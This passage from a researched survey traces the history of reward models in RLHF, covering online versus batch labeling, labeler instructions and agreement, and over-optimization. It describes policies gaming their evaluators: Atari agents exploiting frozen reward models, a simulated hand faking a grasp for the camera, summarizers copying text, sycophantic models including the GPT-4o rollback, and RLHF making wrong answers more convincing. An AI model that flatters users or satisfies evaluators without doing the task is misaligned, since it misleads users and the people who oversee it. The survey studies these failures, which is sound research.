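| Reward model with a single output, 2019–2022 | One number | People compare responses |
| The same design with AI help, such as Skywork-Reward-V2 | One number | People and models select the comparisons |
| Generative reward model trained on comparisons, such as RM-R1 | Reasoning and a verdict | People or models compare responses |
| Rubric with a model as grader | Credit for each criterion | People or models write the criteria, and models grade |
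| Program that checks the answer | Right or wrong | A known answer or a test |

### What the benchmarks measure

Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench in 2024 to test reward models directly. It consists of prompts in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, each paired with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. The share of items passed is essentially the accuracy that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020, but RewardBench covers a wider range of tasks.

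That kind of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy, as the results on Enduro and with the 175-billion-parameter reward model had already suggested. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, a 2024 paper that *RubricBench* cites, therefore looks for tests that predict how well people will like a model after training. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, so human comparisons are the standard even for reward models that did not learn from them. *RubricBench* tests an earlier step by comparing the rubrics that models write with human standards.

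## From continuous labeling to batches

Researchers can collect the human comparisons that train a reward model at different times. In one-off labeling, people give all their judgments before the policy starts training. In batch labeling, they give them in large rounds between training runs, and in online labeling they give them while the policy trains. Many papers call both one-off and batch labeling "offline." The Atari experiments relied on online labeling, and the researchers had good evidence that agents went wrong without it, but by 2020 OpenAI had stopped using it for language models.

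### Why the games needed labels throughout training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested agents that received all their labels at the beginning of training from a synthetic oracle. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys of the same repeated shots.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent meets new situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward. A random Pong player misses almost every ball, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that missing is bad but had little chance to learn that scoring is good, and an agent can get the highest reward under such a model by keeping a volley going forever. With online labeling, the clips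 would have included these volleys, and the oracle would have preferred any clip in which the agent scored.

In a different test in 2018, Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the earlier one in any game, even though its reward model had learned from comparisons spread over the earlier agent's whole training, while the earlier agent had followed partly trained versions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its score from the reward model rose dramatically while its real game score collapsed.

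Part of the problem was the timing of the learned reward, which matched the true reward only roughly over a 25-step clip. In some games, an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the learned reward is given for approaching a treasure, the agent may learn to approach it repeatedly without picking it up.

During ordinary training, the game score also sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. These drops were temporary, because once a bad behavior was common enough to appear in the clips, the labels could lower its predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only after labeling had stopped. Their evidence is limited, since the published training curves show a single run for each of the three games, and the other six games had no comparable collapse.

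Labeling in 2018 already came in rounds. The oracle labeled new clips after every 100,000 steps of play, but people did so only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. A full run with human labelers therefore had around 42 rounds over about ten days. The agents could still learn from a reward model that went uncorrected for hours, as long as the corrections eventually came.

### The online system of 2019

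Ziegler and colleagues at first believed that online labeling would be crucial for language models too. They worried that a reward model trained on text from the original GPT-2 would be a poor judge of text from a policy that had moved far away from it. Their system therefore kept sending new text to labelers during the 2 million episodes of training, each of which was one response. The number of labels it needed before episode *n* was

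*l*(*n*) = *N*₀ + (*N* − *N*₀) × (1 − (1 − *n* / 2,000,000)²)

where *N*₀ is the number of labels collected before training and *N* is the total. Suppose that *N*₀ is 10,000 and *N* is 60,000. The system then needs 31,875 labels by episode 500,000, 47,500 by the halfway point and all 60,000 by the end. Three quarters of the labels that arrive during training arrive in the first half. The 2018 Atari schedule used a different formula but gives almost exactly the same share.

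If the labels fell behind this schedule, training paused until the labelers caught up. To make pauses less likely, the system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers. It retrained the reward model 19 times at equal intervals in the number of labels, which would be roughly every 2,500 labels in this example, and each time it used all the labels collected so far.

Some questions mixed two responses from the original model with two from the current policy. The researchers used the answers to keep a running estimate of how often labelers preferred the policy's responses, and also to train the reward model.

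To test whether continuous labeling was worthwhile, the researchers also trained models on labels collected only once, all for text from the original model. Labelers then compared the two kinds of model on 1,024 texts per task.

| Task | Labels per model | Online model preferred | One-off model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
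| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labeling made no difference for style but seemed to help with summaries. The researchers also noticed that the model trained on labels collected all at once often wrote inaccurate summaries. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit result as 71% instead of 64%, without explaining the difference.

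The gain on summaries is less certain than it looks in the table. With 1,024 texts, the random choice of texts accounts for only a point or two, but results also varied a great deal between training runs, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. In the same evaluations, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000, which is hard to explain unless chance played a large part. On ROUGE, online labeling was 3 points better for news articles and about level for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the 3-point gap may be largely noise, and the same doubt applies to the human judgments.

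The test also did not use one of the main advantages of one-off labeling, the time it allows for slower and more careful checking. The researchers had expected to need online labels, so they asked for the same very fast turnaround in the one-off runs.

### Why OpenAI gave up online labeling

Although Ziegler and colleagues thought online labeling had been necessary for their best summaries, they decided not to continue with it. They gave three reasons:

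- The software was complicated. Labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran together as one distributed system, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run.
- Faults were hard to find, because nobody could work on one part at a time. Often the only way to debug an online run was to switch briefly to one-off training, fix the problem and switch back.
- Label quality suffered. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, had to check their work as the answers came in. By the time it identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

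The quality checks were also poorly suited to online labeling. Scale AI mixed test questions with known answers in with the real ones, using text from the original model. As the policy changed, its text began to look different from the text in the test questions, so workers could in principle tell which questions were tests. Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality limited their results and that online labeling had made it worse. Their released code supports only a single round of label collection.

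The researchers proposed batches as a compromise. Labelers would judge a batch of text from the pretrained model, and the researchers would train a reward model on those judgments, then train the policy with the reward model frozen. Labelers would then judge a batch of the policy's text, and the cycle would repeat. Each batch could take far longer to label than an online system allows, and the researchers could improve the reward model without changing anything else. In a 2016 project on dialogue, Jiwei Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after finding in simulation that online and batch training performed about equally well.

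### Large rounds in 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues used this plan for their summarization project, alternating between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on all the labels so far. For each batch they sampled from whichever models seemed most useful at the time, without a systematic schedule, and they thought a simpler procedure would probably have worked as well. Their records list the source of every comparison, so one can reconstruct the rounds. The total below is slightly less than the 64,832 comparisons they report elsewhere.

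| Reward model | Comparisons in total | New since the last reward model | New ones that include a summary from a PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 |
| Fourth (final) | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 |

Most of the data therefore came from supervised models and human-written summaries, and only about 23% of the comparisons involved a policy trained with PPO. Most of those came at the end, when they made up more than two thirds of the new labels. The second round also included about 4,200 comparisons with summaries that the first reward model had scored highest out of eight.

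Batches also made it easier to notice if labelers' standards were changing. Most batches included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones, and labelers preferred the human-written ones at a roughly constant rate across batches.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle for InstructGPT in which labelers compare responses from the best current policy, and the researchers then train a new reward model and a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from PPO policies, but they don't give the proportions.

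The policy now trained for much longer before anyone corrected its reward:

| Experiment | How long the reward model stayed fixed during policy training |
|---|---|
| 2017, Christiano and colleagues | It kept training alongside the policy |
| 2018, Ibarz and colleagues | 100,000 steps, with new human labels about every 1.2 million steps |
| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, online summaries | 100,000 summaries on average, or up to 7.5 million tokens |
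| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues | 1 million summaries, or up to 48 million tokens |
| 2022, Ouyang and colleagues | All of policy training |

Counting each token as a step, the 2020 policies trained on a frozen reward model for about as long as an entire Atari run.

### How a frozen reward model became tolerable

Freezing the reward model had ruined the agents in some games, yet it worked for summaries and for InstructGPT. None of the five experiments was designed to explain this. The best-supported explanation is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model and so near the text that the labelers had judged. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same frozen reward model and changed only the strength of the penalty. The summaries improved under a strong penalty but became worse than before training when the penalty was weak enough. A frozen reward model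 can therefore fail for text as well, but researchers can avoid this by keeping the penalty strong enough.

This does not prove that a similar penalty would have prevented the Atari agents' failures, because nobody tried one. The nearest equivalent was the 2018 imitation loss, which kept pulling the agent toward an expert's recorded moves. Those recordings helped most in a group of games that included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the frozen reward models failed. The paper doesn't make clear whether the new agents in that test also learned from the recordings. If they did, imitation wasn't enough to protect them. One likely reason is that the imitation loss applied only to situations in the recordings, while the KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes.

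Starting from a pretrained model probably helped too, because it made the first batch of comparisons informative. The best evidence is the 2019 style tasks, where labels collected once on the starting model's text worked as well as online labels. But the summarization models in the same project also started from a pretrained model and had the same kind of penalty, and they may still have gained from online labels.

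As a Pong player improves, it reaches positions that a beginner never sees, so both the situations and the actions change during training. A summarizer gets the same kind of Reddit posts however well it writes, so only its responses change. This difference between games and text probably made the reward model's task easier for text, though no experiment isolated the effect.

Repeated rounds of labeling are the remaining candidate. In 2020 the last round included many summaries from PPO policies that had drifted between 4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy drifted 18 nats, so its reward model had already been trained on summaries from policies about that far away. This probably made the final reward model more reliable, but Stiennon and colleagues did not test it by training a reward model on the same number of comparisons without the PPO summaries.

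*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such rounds, using one reward model as the true preferences. The gap between the learned reward and the true one shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never disappeared. Starting every round from the original policy instead of the latest one was the most robust method, and it left less room for optimization. OpenAI had done the same in 2020, when each PPO policy started from a supervised model. Rounds mattered less for InstructGPT, because most of its comparisons were between outputs from supervised models.

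Batches can also work outside text. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used them for agents that carry out spoken or written requests in a simulated environment. The researchers started with an agent that had learned by imitation and collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked it to build a tower. They trained a reward model on people's judgments of these episodes, used it to train a new agent, and repeated the cycle once. The experiment was a proof of concept on a single task, and they left open how best to alternate training with human interaction.

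### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Within weeks of the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues used much shorter rounds, updating their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with the models. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The data came first from the initial models, then from models that generated several replies and kept those an early reward model scored highly, and finally from the weekly updated policies.

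Each round of what Bai and colleagues call "online" training produced new reward models and new policies, so it was closer to the batch scheme that Ziegler and colleagues had proposed. The main purpose was to collect comparisons between good replies. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre replies has little basis for telling a good reply from an excellent one, yet a policy in training soon produces replies near the top of the reward model's range. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the same explanation for repeated rounds and adds that they are expensive and slow.

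Crowd workers preferred the models from the weekly rounds to those trained on the fixed dataset. The weekly models could have won for other reasons, such as having more data, so Bai and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with the same amount of data and the same settings. These supported the conclusion that fresh labels helped. This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the 2019 summaries, although the judges were again the kind of people who had supplied the training labels. Conversation may also benefit more from fresh labels than summarization does, because a model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for its next one. Changing the policy therefore changes the prompts it receives, much as a better Pong player reaches new positions.

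### Recent results on fresh and fixed data

Most published RLHF systems still collect their preference data once, from fixed policies, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). Direct preference optimization encouraged this because it is designed to train on a fixed set of comparisons. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies suggesting that training on fresh samples from the current policy often gives better results, but argues that methods using fixed data are still worth developing.

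The largest reported advantage for online labeling comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model step by step as people's choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their Gemma models matched the performance of ordinary one-off RLHF with 200,000. They expect the advantage to grow with scale, so that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

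Asghari and colleagues' system differed from ordinary RLHF in more than timing. It estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used this to choose which comparisons to ask people about. Christiano and colleagues had tried a cruder version of this in 2017, with mixed results. The system also added a small positive amount to every reward signal. Asghari and colleagues credit the improvement to these features together, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to online labeling alone.

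*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite in preference training across languages. It compared direct preference optimization on a fixed dataset with a version that kept sampling new responses, 16 per prompt, and used the same separate reward model to score both. The fixed-dataset version gained about 0.6 on the study's scale within 200 steps and kept the gain. The version with new samples stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates and keeps scoring highly.

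The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *CroCo* sampled new responses but kept its reward model fixed, while the DeepMind system kept correcting its reward model with new choices. Fresh samples with a fixed reward model also failed in the 2018 Atari test. Sampling new text without collecting new judgments can therefore make matters worse, because training can push the policy toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

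Many developers nevertheless sample new text without collecting new human labels, because the labels are expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF Workflow, a method in which a previously trained reward model labels the language model's new responses. Meta's Llama 3 also went through several stages of sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The 2025 paper itself proposes correcting the reward model for changes in the policy's output, using only existing human labels.

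## What the labelers rewarded

New labels keep the reward model up to date with the policy, but it can learn from them only what the labelers took into account. Labelers judge what a clip or text shows, in the time they have, by the standard in their instructions. Policies have learned those standards closely, including some that the researchers never intended.

### One or two sentences per task

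For the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a short general guide and one or two sentences on each task. Contractors who labeled Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip may not show what a game is about.

The order of priorities in those sentences mattered. For the one-legged Hopper, moving right came first and height only broke ties. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first and speed broke ties. Human labels led to better performance than the oracle's on Ant. The standard Ant reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the labelers' preference did.

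Giving credit for steps toward a goal, as labelers also did when Enduro agents got closer to passing a car, is called reward shaping.

In the pendulum task, the cart sometimes rolled off the screen, so labelers were instructed to prefer an upright pendulum they could see to one they couldn't. In the Reacher task, they were supposed to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance from the target to one that was near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest. A reward that fell in proportion to distance could have the same total for both clips, so this rule determined the shape of the reward.

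### Shaping that went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues gave contractors similar instructions in 2018, but this time the contractors' attempts at shaping mostly hurt. Human labels beat the oracle's only in BeamRider, were about as good in most games, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The contractors' choice is understandable, since a 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but no points. The 2017 guide to Breakout also lists hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. Similar attempts at shaping led to the "reward pits" and the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

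Careless mistakes were a smaller problem. The contractors mislabeled 5–10% of pairs, and when the researchers made the oracle err at similar rates, it did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. So the trouble in Pong and Breakout probably came from the standard the contractors applied. Missing a detail could also be harmless. In Qbert, human labels didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two within a clip, but the learned reward matched the game score well over 1,000 steps.

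Ibarz and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues, who argued that people are bad at shaping rewards. The successes on Ant and Enduro suggest a narrower conclusion, that partial credit helps when the behavior it rewards leads to the goal. Getting closer to a car does, but an easy hit after a dropped ball doesn't. However, all these results with human labels come from single runs, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance.

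### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the method describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the policy learned to move the hand into the camera's line of sight, which made it look as if the hand had taken hold of the object. The labelers were watching a flat video and had no good way to judge depth, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

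Nothing suggests that the policy had any notion of deceiving people. Training makes behavior more likely if people prefer it, and a hand in front of the object looked like success from that camera angle. OpenAI published this as an anecdote, without figures, but it is an early example of a policy that satisfied the evaluator without doing the task.

### Summarizers that copied

The 2019 summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues produced a similar problem in text. After reinforcement learning on 60,000 labels, the models that started from plain GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Nothing in the models' design encouraged copying, but the labelers rated the results highly.

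The table shows how often labelers preferred the copying model to each alternative. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement.

| Alternative | Copying model preferred, Reddit | Copying model preferred, news | Alternative accurate, Reddit | Alternative accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
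| GPT-2 after SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same SFT model after reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% | – | – |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% | – | – |

The copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. (The paper's text gives these as 90% and 95%, but the counts work out to 87% and 97%.) Copying helps accuracy because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed the meaning.

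The copying was somewhat selective. The model opened its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so." But GPT-2 without fine-tuning also skipped such openings, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copying. Labelers also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source, which anyone can extract without a language model.

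Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the source, but did not tell them to mark down copying. Plain GPT-2 sometimes copied, and training reinforced those summaries because they were accurate. On this reading, the labelers followed their instructions, producing a model that is dull but, in the paper's words, "at least does not lie."

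The second interpretation is that labelers mainly looked for copying as a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers turned to this interpretation because the first one doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers didn't notice the habit during training, partly because online labeling made quality control harder.

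### How much the labelers agreed

To check the data afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions per task that five labelers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered them too. The table shows how often two people picked the same text as the best of four. The last column is from the 2020 project, where labelers chose between two summaries.

| Who agreed with whom | Happy continuations, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
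|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |

Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time in 2019. Summaries can fail in several ways, and a labeler choosing among four flawed ones must decide whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence.

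On the 2019 Reddit summaries, labelers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. The evidence is thin, since the figure for agreement between researchers and labelers has a margin of 5 points. The paper is also inconsistent, because its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, while its table assigns those figures to pairs of labelers. If the main text is right, these figures don't support the idea of a shared shortcut.

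The quality checks would also have missed a shortcut that labelers shared. The "known" answers to Scale AI's test questions were the ones several trusted labelers had agreed on. Such tests remove careless workers, but if the trusted labelers favored copied text, the tests reward other labelers for favoring it too.

### Training the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix this in 2020. They defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and used labelers to get more of that judgment than they could supply themselves. Before writing the labelers' instructions, they compared many summaries on their own and discussed disagreements with a few early hires.

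New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements on video calls. They were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one incentive to rush.

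Before seeing the post, labelers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean. This made them read the summary as its eventual reader would and exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. They then compared the summary with the post.

The instructions listed six qualities of a summary in rough order of weight, with capturing the essence of the post first, clarity second and accuracy third. One hard case was a post about a woman who dreaded shopping for wedding dresses because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

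Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%), though the margins of error overlap. Both figures come from comparisons of summaries generated by the small supervised model. Over the whole training set, the researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time. The 2019 figure of 38% is hard to compare directly with the 2020 figure of 77%, because the first comes from choices among four options and the second from choices between two. On a scale from guessing (0%) to perfect agreement (100%), the 2019 figure is at 17% and the 2020 figure is at 54%.

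Copying didn't return in the larger model trained on human feedback, where 46% of word pairs also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model it started from and 61% for the pretrained model. Better labeling can't be the only reason, because starting from a supervised model had already cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts to 6% in 2019.

Results from the 2020 project also help decide between the two interpretations. On news articles, the newly trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, rating them 6.2 out of 7 against 5.5. The researchers examined 143 of these cases and found 20 where the labelers preferred the copied sentences by 3 points or more. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The dataset's summaries were highlights from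 news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

Poor reference summaries may explain much of the 2019 result for news, but the Reddit result seems to have more to do with the labelers. In 2019, labelers chose a post's first three sentences over the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly with trained labelers. The 2020 project had also filtered out low-quality human summaries, so the labelers may not explain the whole difference.

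### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT's labelers had to judge almost any request, including sensitive ones. Ouyang and colleagues screened their 40 or so contractors with a test that measured, among other things, how well candidates agreed with the researchers on which passages were sensitive and how to rank responses. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about equally often. So screening didn't make the labelers more consistent with each other, and InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on the particular people who had trained it.

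When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They also changed what labelers were to put first, from helpfulness to the user during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

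The researchers at first asked labelers whether a response was potentially harmful, but this was too hard to judge from the text because it depended on how somebody would later use the response. So they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group of people and not to "human values" in general. They trace its preferences to several sources:

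- The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were doing a paid job.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a chat room, so the labels partly reflect their views and those of OpenAI.
- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model. They may want things that the people who use their products do not, such as more time spent on the product.
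- Those customers came mostly from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees, so the group leaned toward the company's own contacts.

Labelers also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they were judging responses to someone else's request. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, so the data could seldom show where people disagreed. The researchers add that the average preference may be the wrong target. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give its members' judgments more weight. They suggest models that can adapt to different groups, but note that a model adapted to one group can still affect everyone else.

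### Answers that win approval

A labeler can check a summary against a short post but has no source to check for many questions put to a chatbot, so an answer that sounds confident or agrees with the user may seem better than it is. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. In existing human preference data, they also found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so human labels are only part of the cause.

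OpenAI had to withdraw a model for this reason in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company began to reverse the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial, like the thumbs-up ratings, measured whether people liked the answers, so it could miss the same problem.

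People can like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. But they rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would make a model more sycophantic.

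In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each result. After RLHF, people approved of the models' work more often, but it was correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

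This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code and argued that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and its reward unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The study therefore shows what can happen when a reward is badly flawed, but not how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

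Researchers proposed remedies for this kind of problem early. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, since people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that a flaw exists. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate work that they can't easily judge alone.

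## What happens when the reward model is pushed too far

The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it would be an approximation even if every labeler judged perfectly. Training a policy to raise the reward model's score therefore improves the policy only up to a point. Past that point, quality falls while the score keeps rising, an effect called over-optimization. The Atari agents trained with frozen reward models had shown this effect, and the language experiments measured more precisely when it begins.

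### Why a higher score can mean worse text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One cause is selection. Suppose the reward model's score for a summary is the summary's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. A summary with a very high score probably owes part of it to a lucky error. Under these assumptions, a summary that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but a higher score still means a better summary on average.

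For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the responses people compared, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy trained on this reward will write longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Nobody compared answers that long, so the reward model has no labels showing that they are worse. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

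### Summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues traced this decline in detail with the 2020 experiment that varied only β, the weight on the KL penalty. They trained all the policies against a reward model from their third round of labeling, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries. Because the reference summaries averaged a score of 0, the reward model's scores could be used to predict the results. For example, a policy whose summaries score around 1 should win roughly 73% of the comparisons.

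With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, labelers' preference for the summaries fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

How far a policy drifted from the supervised model depended heavily on β. Of the policies trained against this reward model for further labeling, one with β = 0.10 drifted 3.8 nats and one with β = 0.05 drifted 19. The researchers also published samples from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Each of the eight published samples contains three question marks, a misspelled "thoughtwise," the word "dumbass" and a plea ending in "pls" or "pls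 help."

These summaries still describe the right post, and each one states a problem, its harmful effects and a request for help. The reward model had probably learned to reward those elements from the many posts that asked for advice. The policy then found a wording that scored highly on all three and used it for every post.

### ROUGE fails sooner

Over-optimization also affects rewards that aren't learned. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, and compared the results with those from three reward models. They used best-of-*n* sampling, which only needs to rank the summaries, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models don't matter. The preference rate for ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than for any of the reward models.

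The test went up to *n* = 2,048, which is milder optimization than it sounds. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the starting model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 6.6 nats for *n* = 2,048.

### Measuring the curve with a model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human labelers would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose score counts as the true reward by definition.

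They measured distance from the starting policy as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found two formulas that fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning with PPO: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

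To find the peak for best-of-*n*, set the slope, α − 2β*d*, to zero. The peak lies at *d* = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, that is *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak, but it is the distance.)

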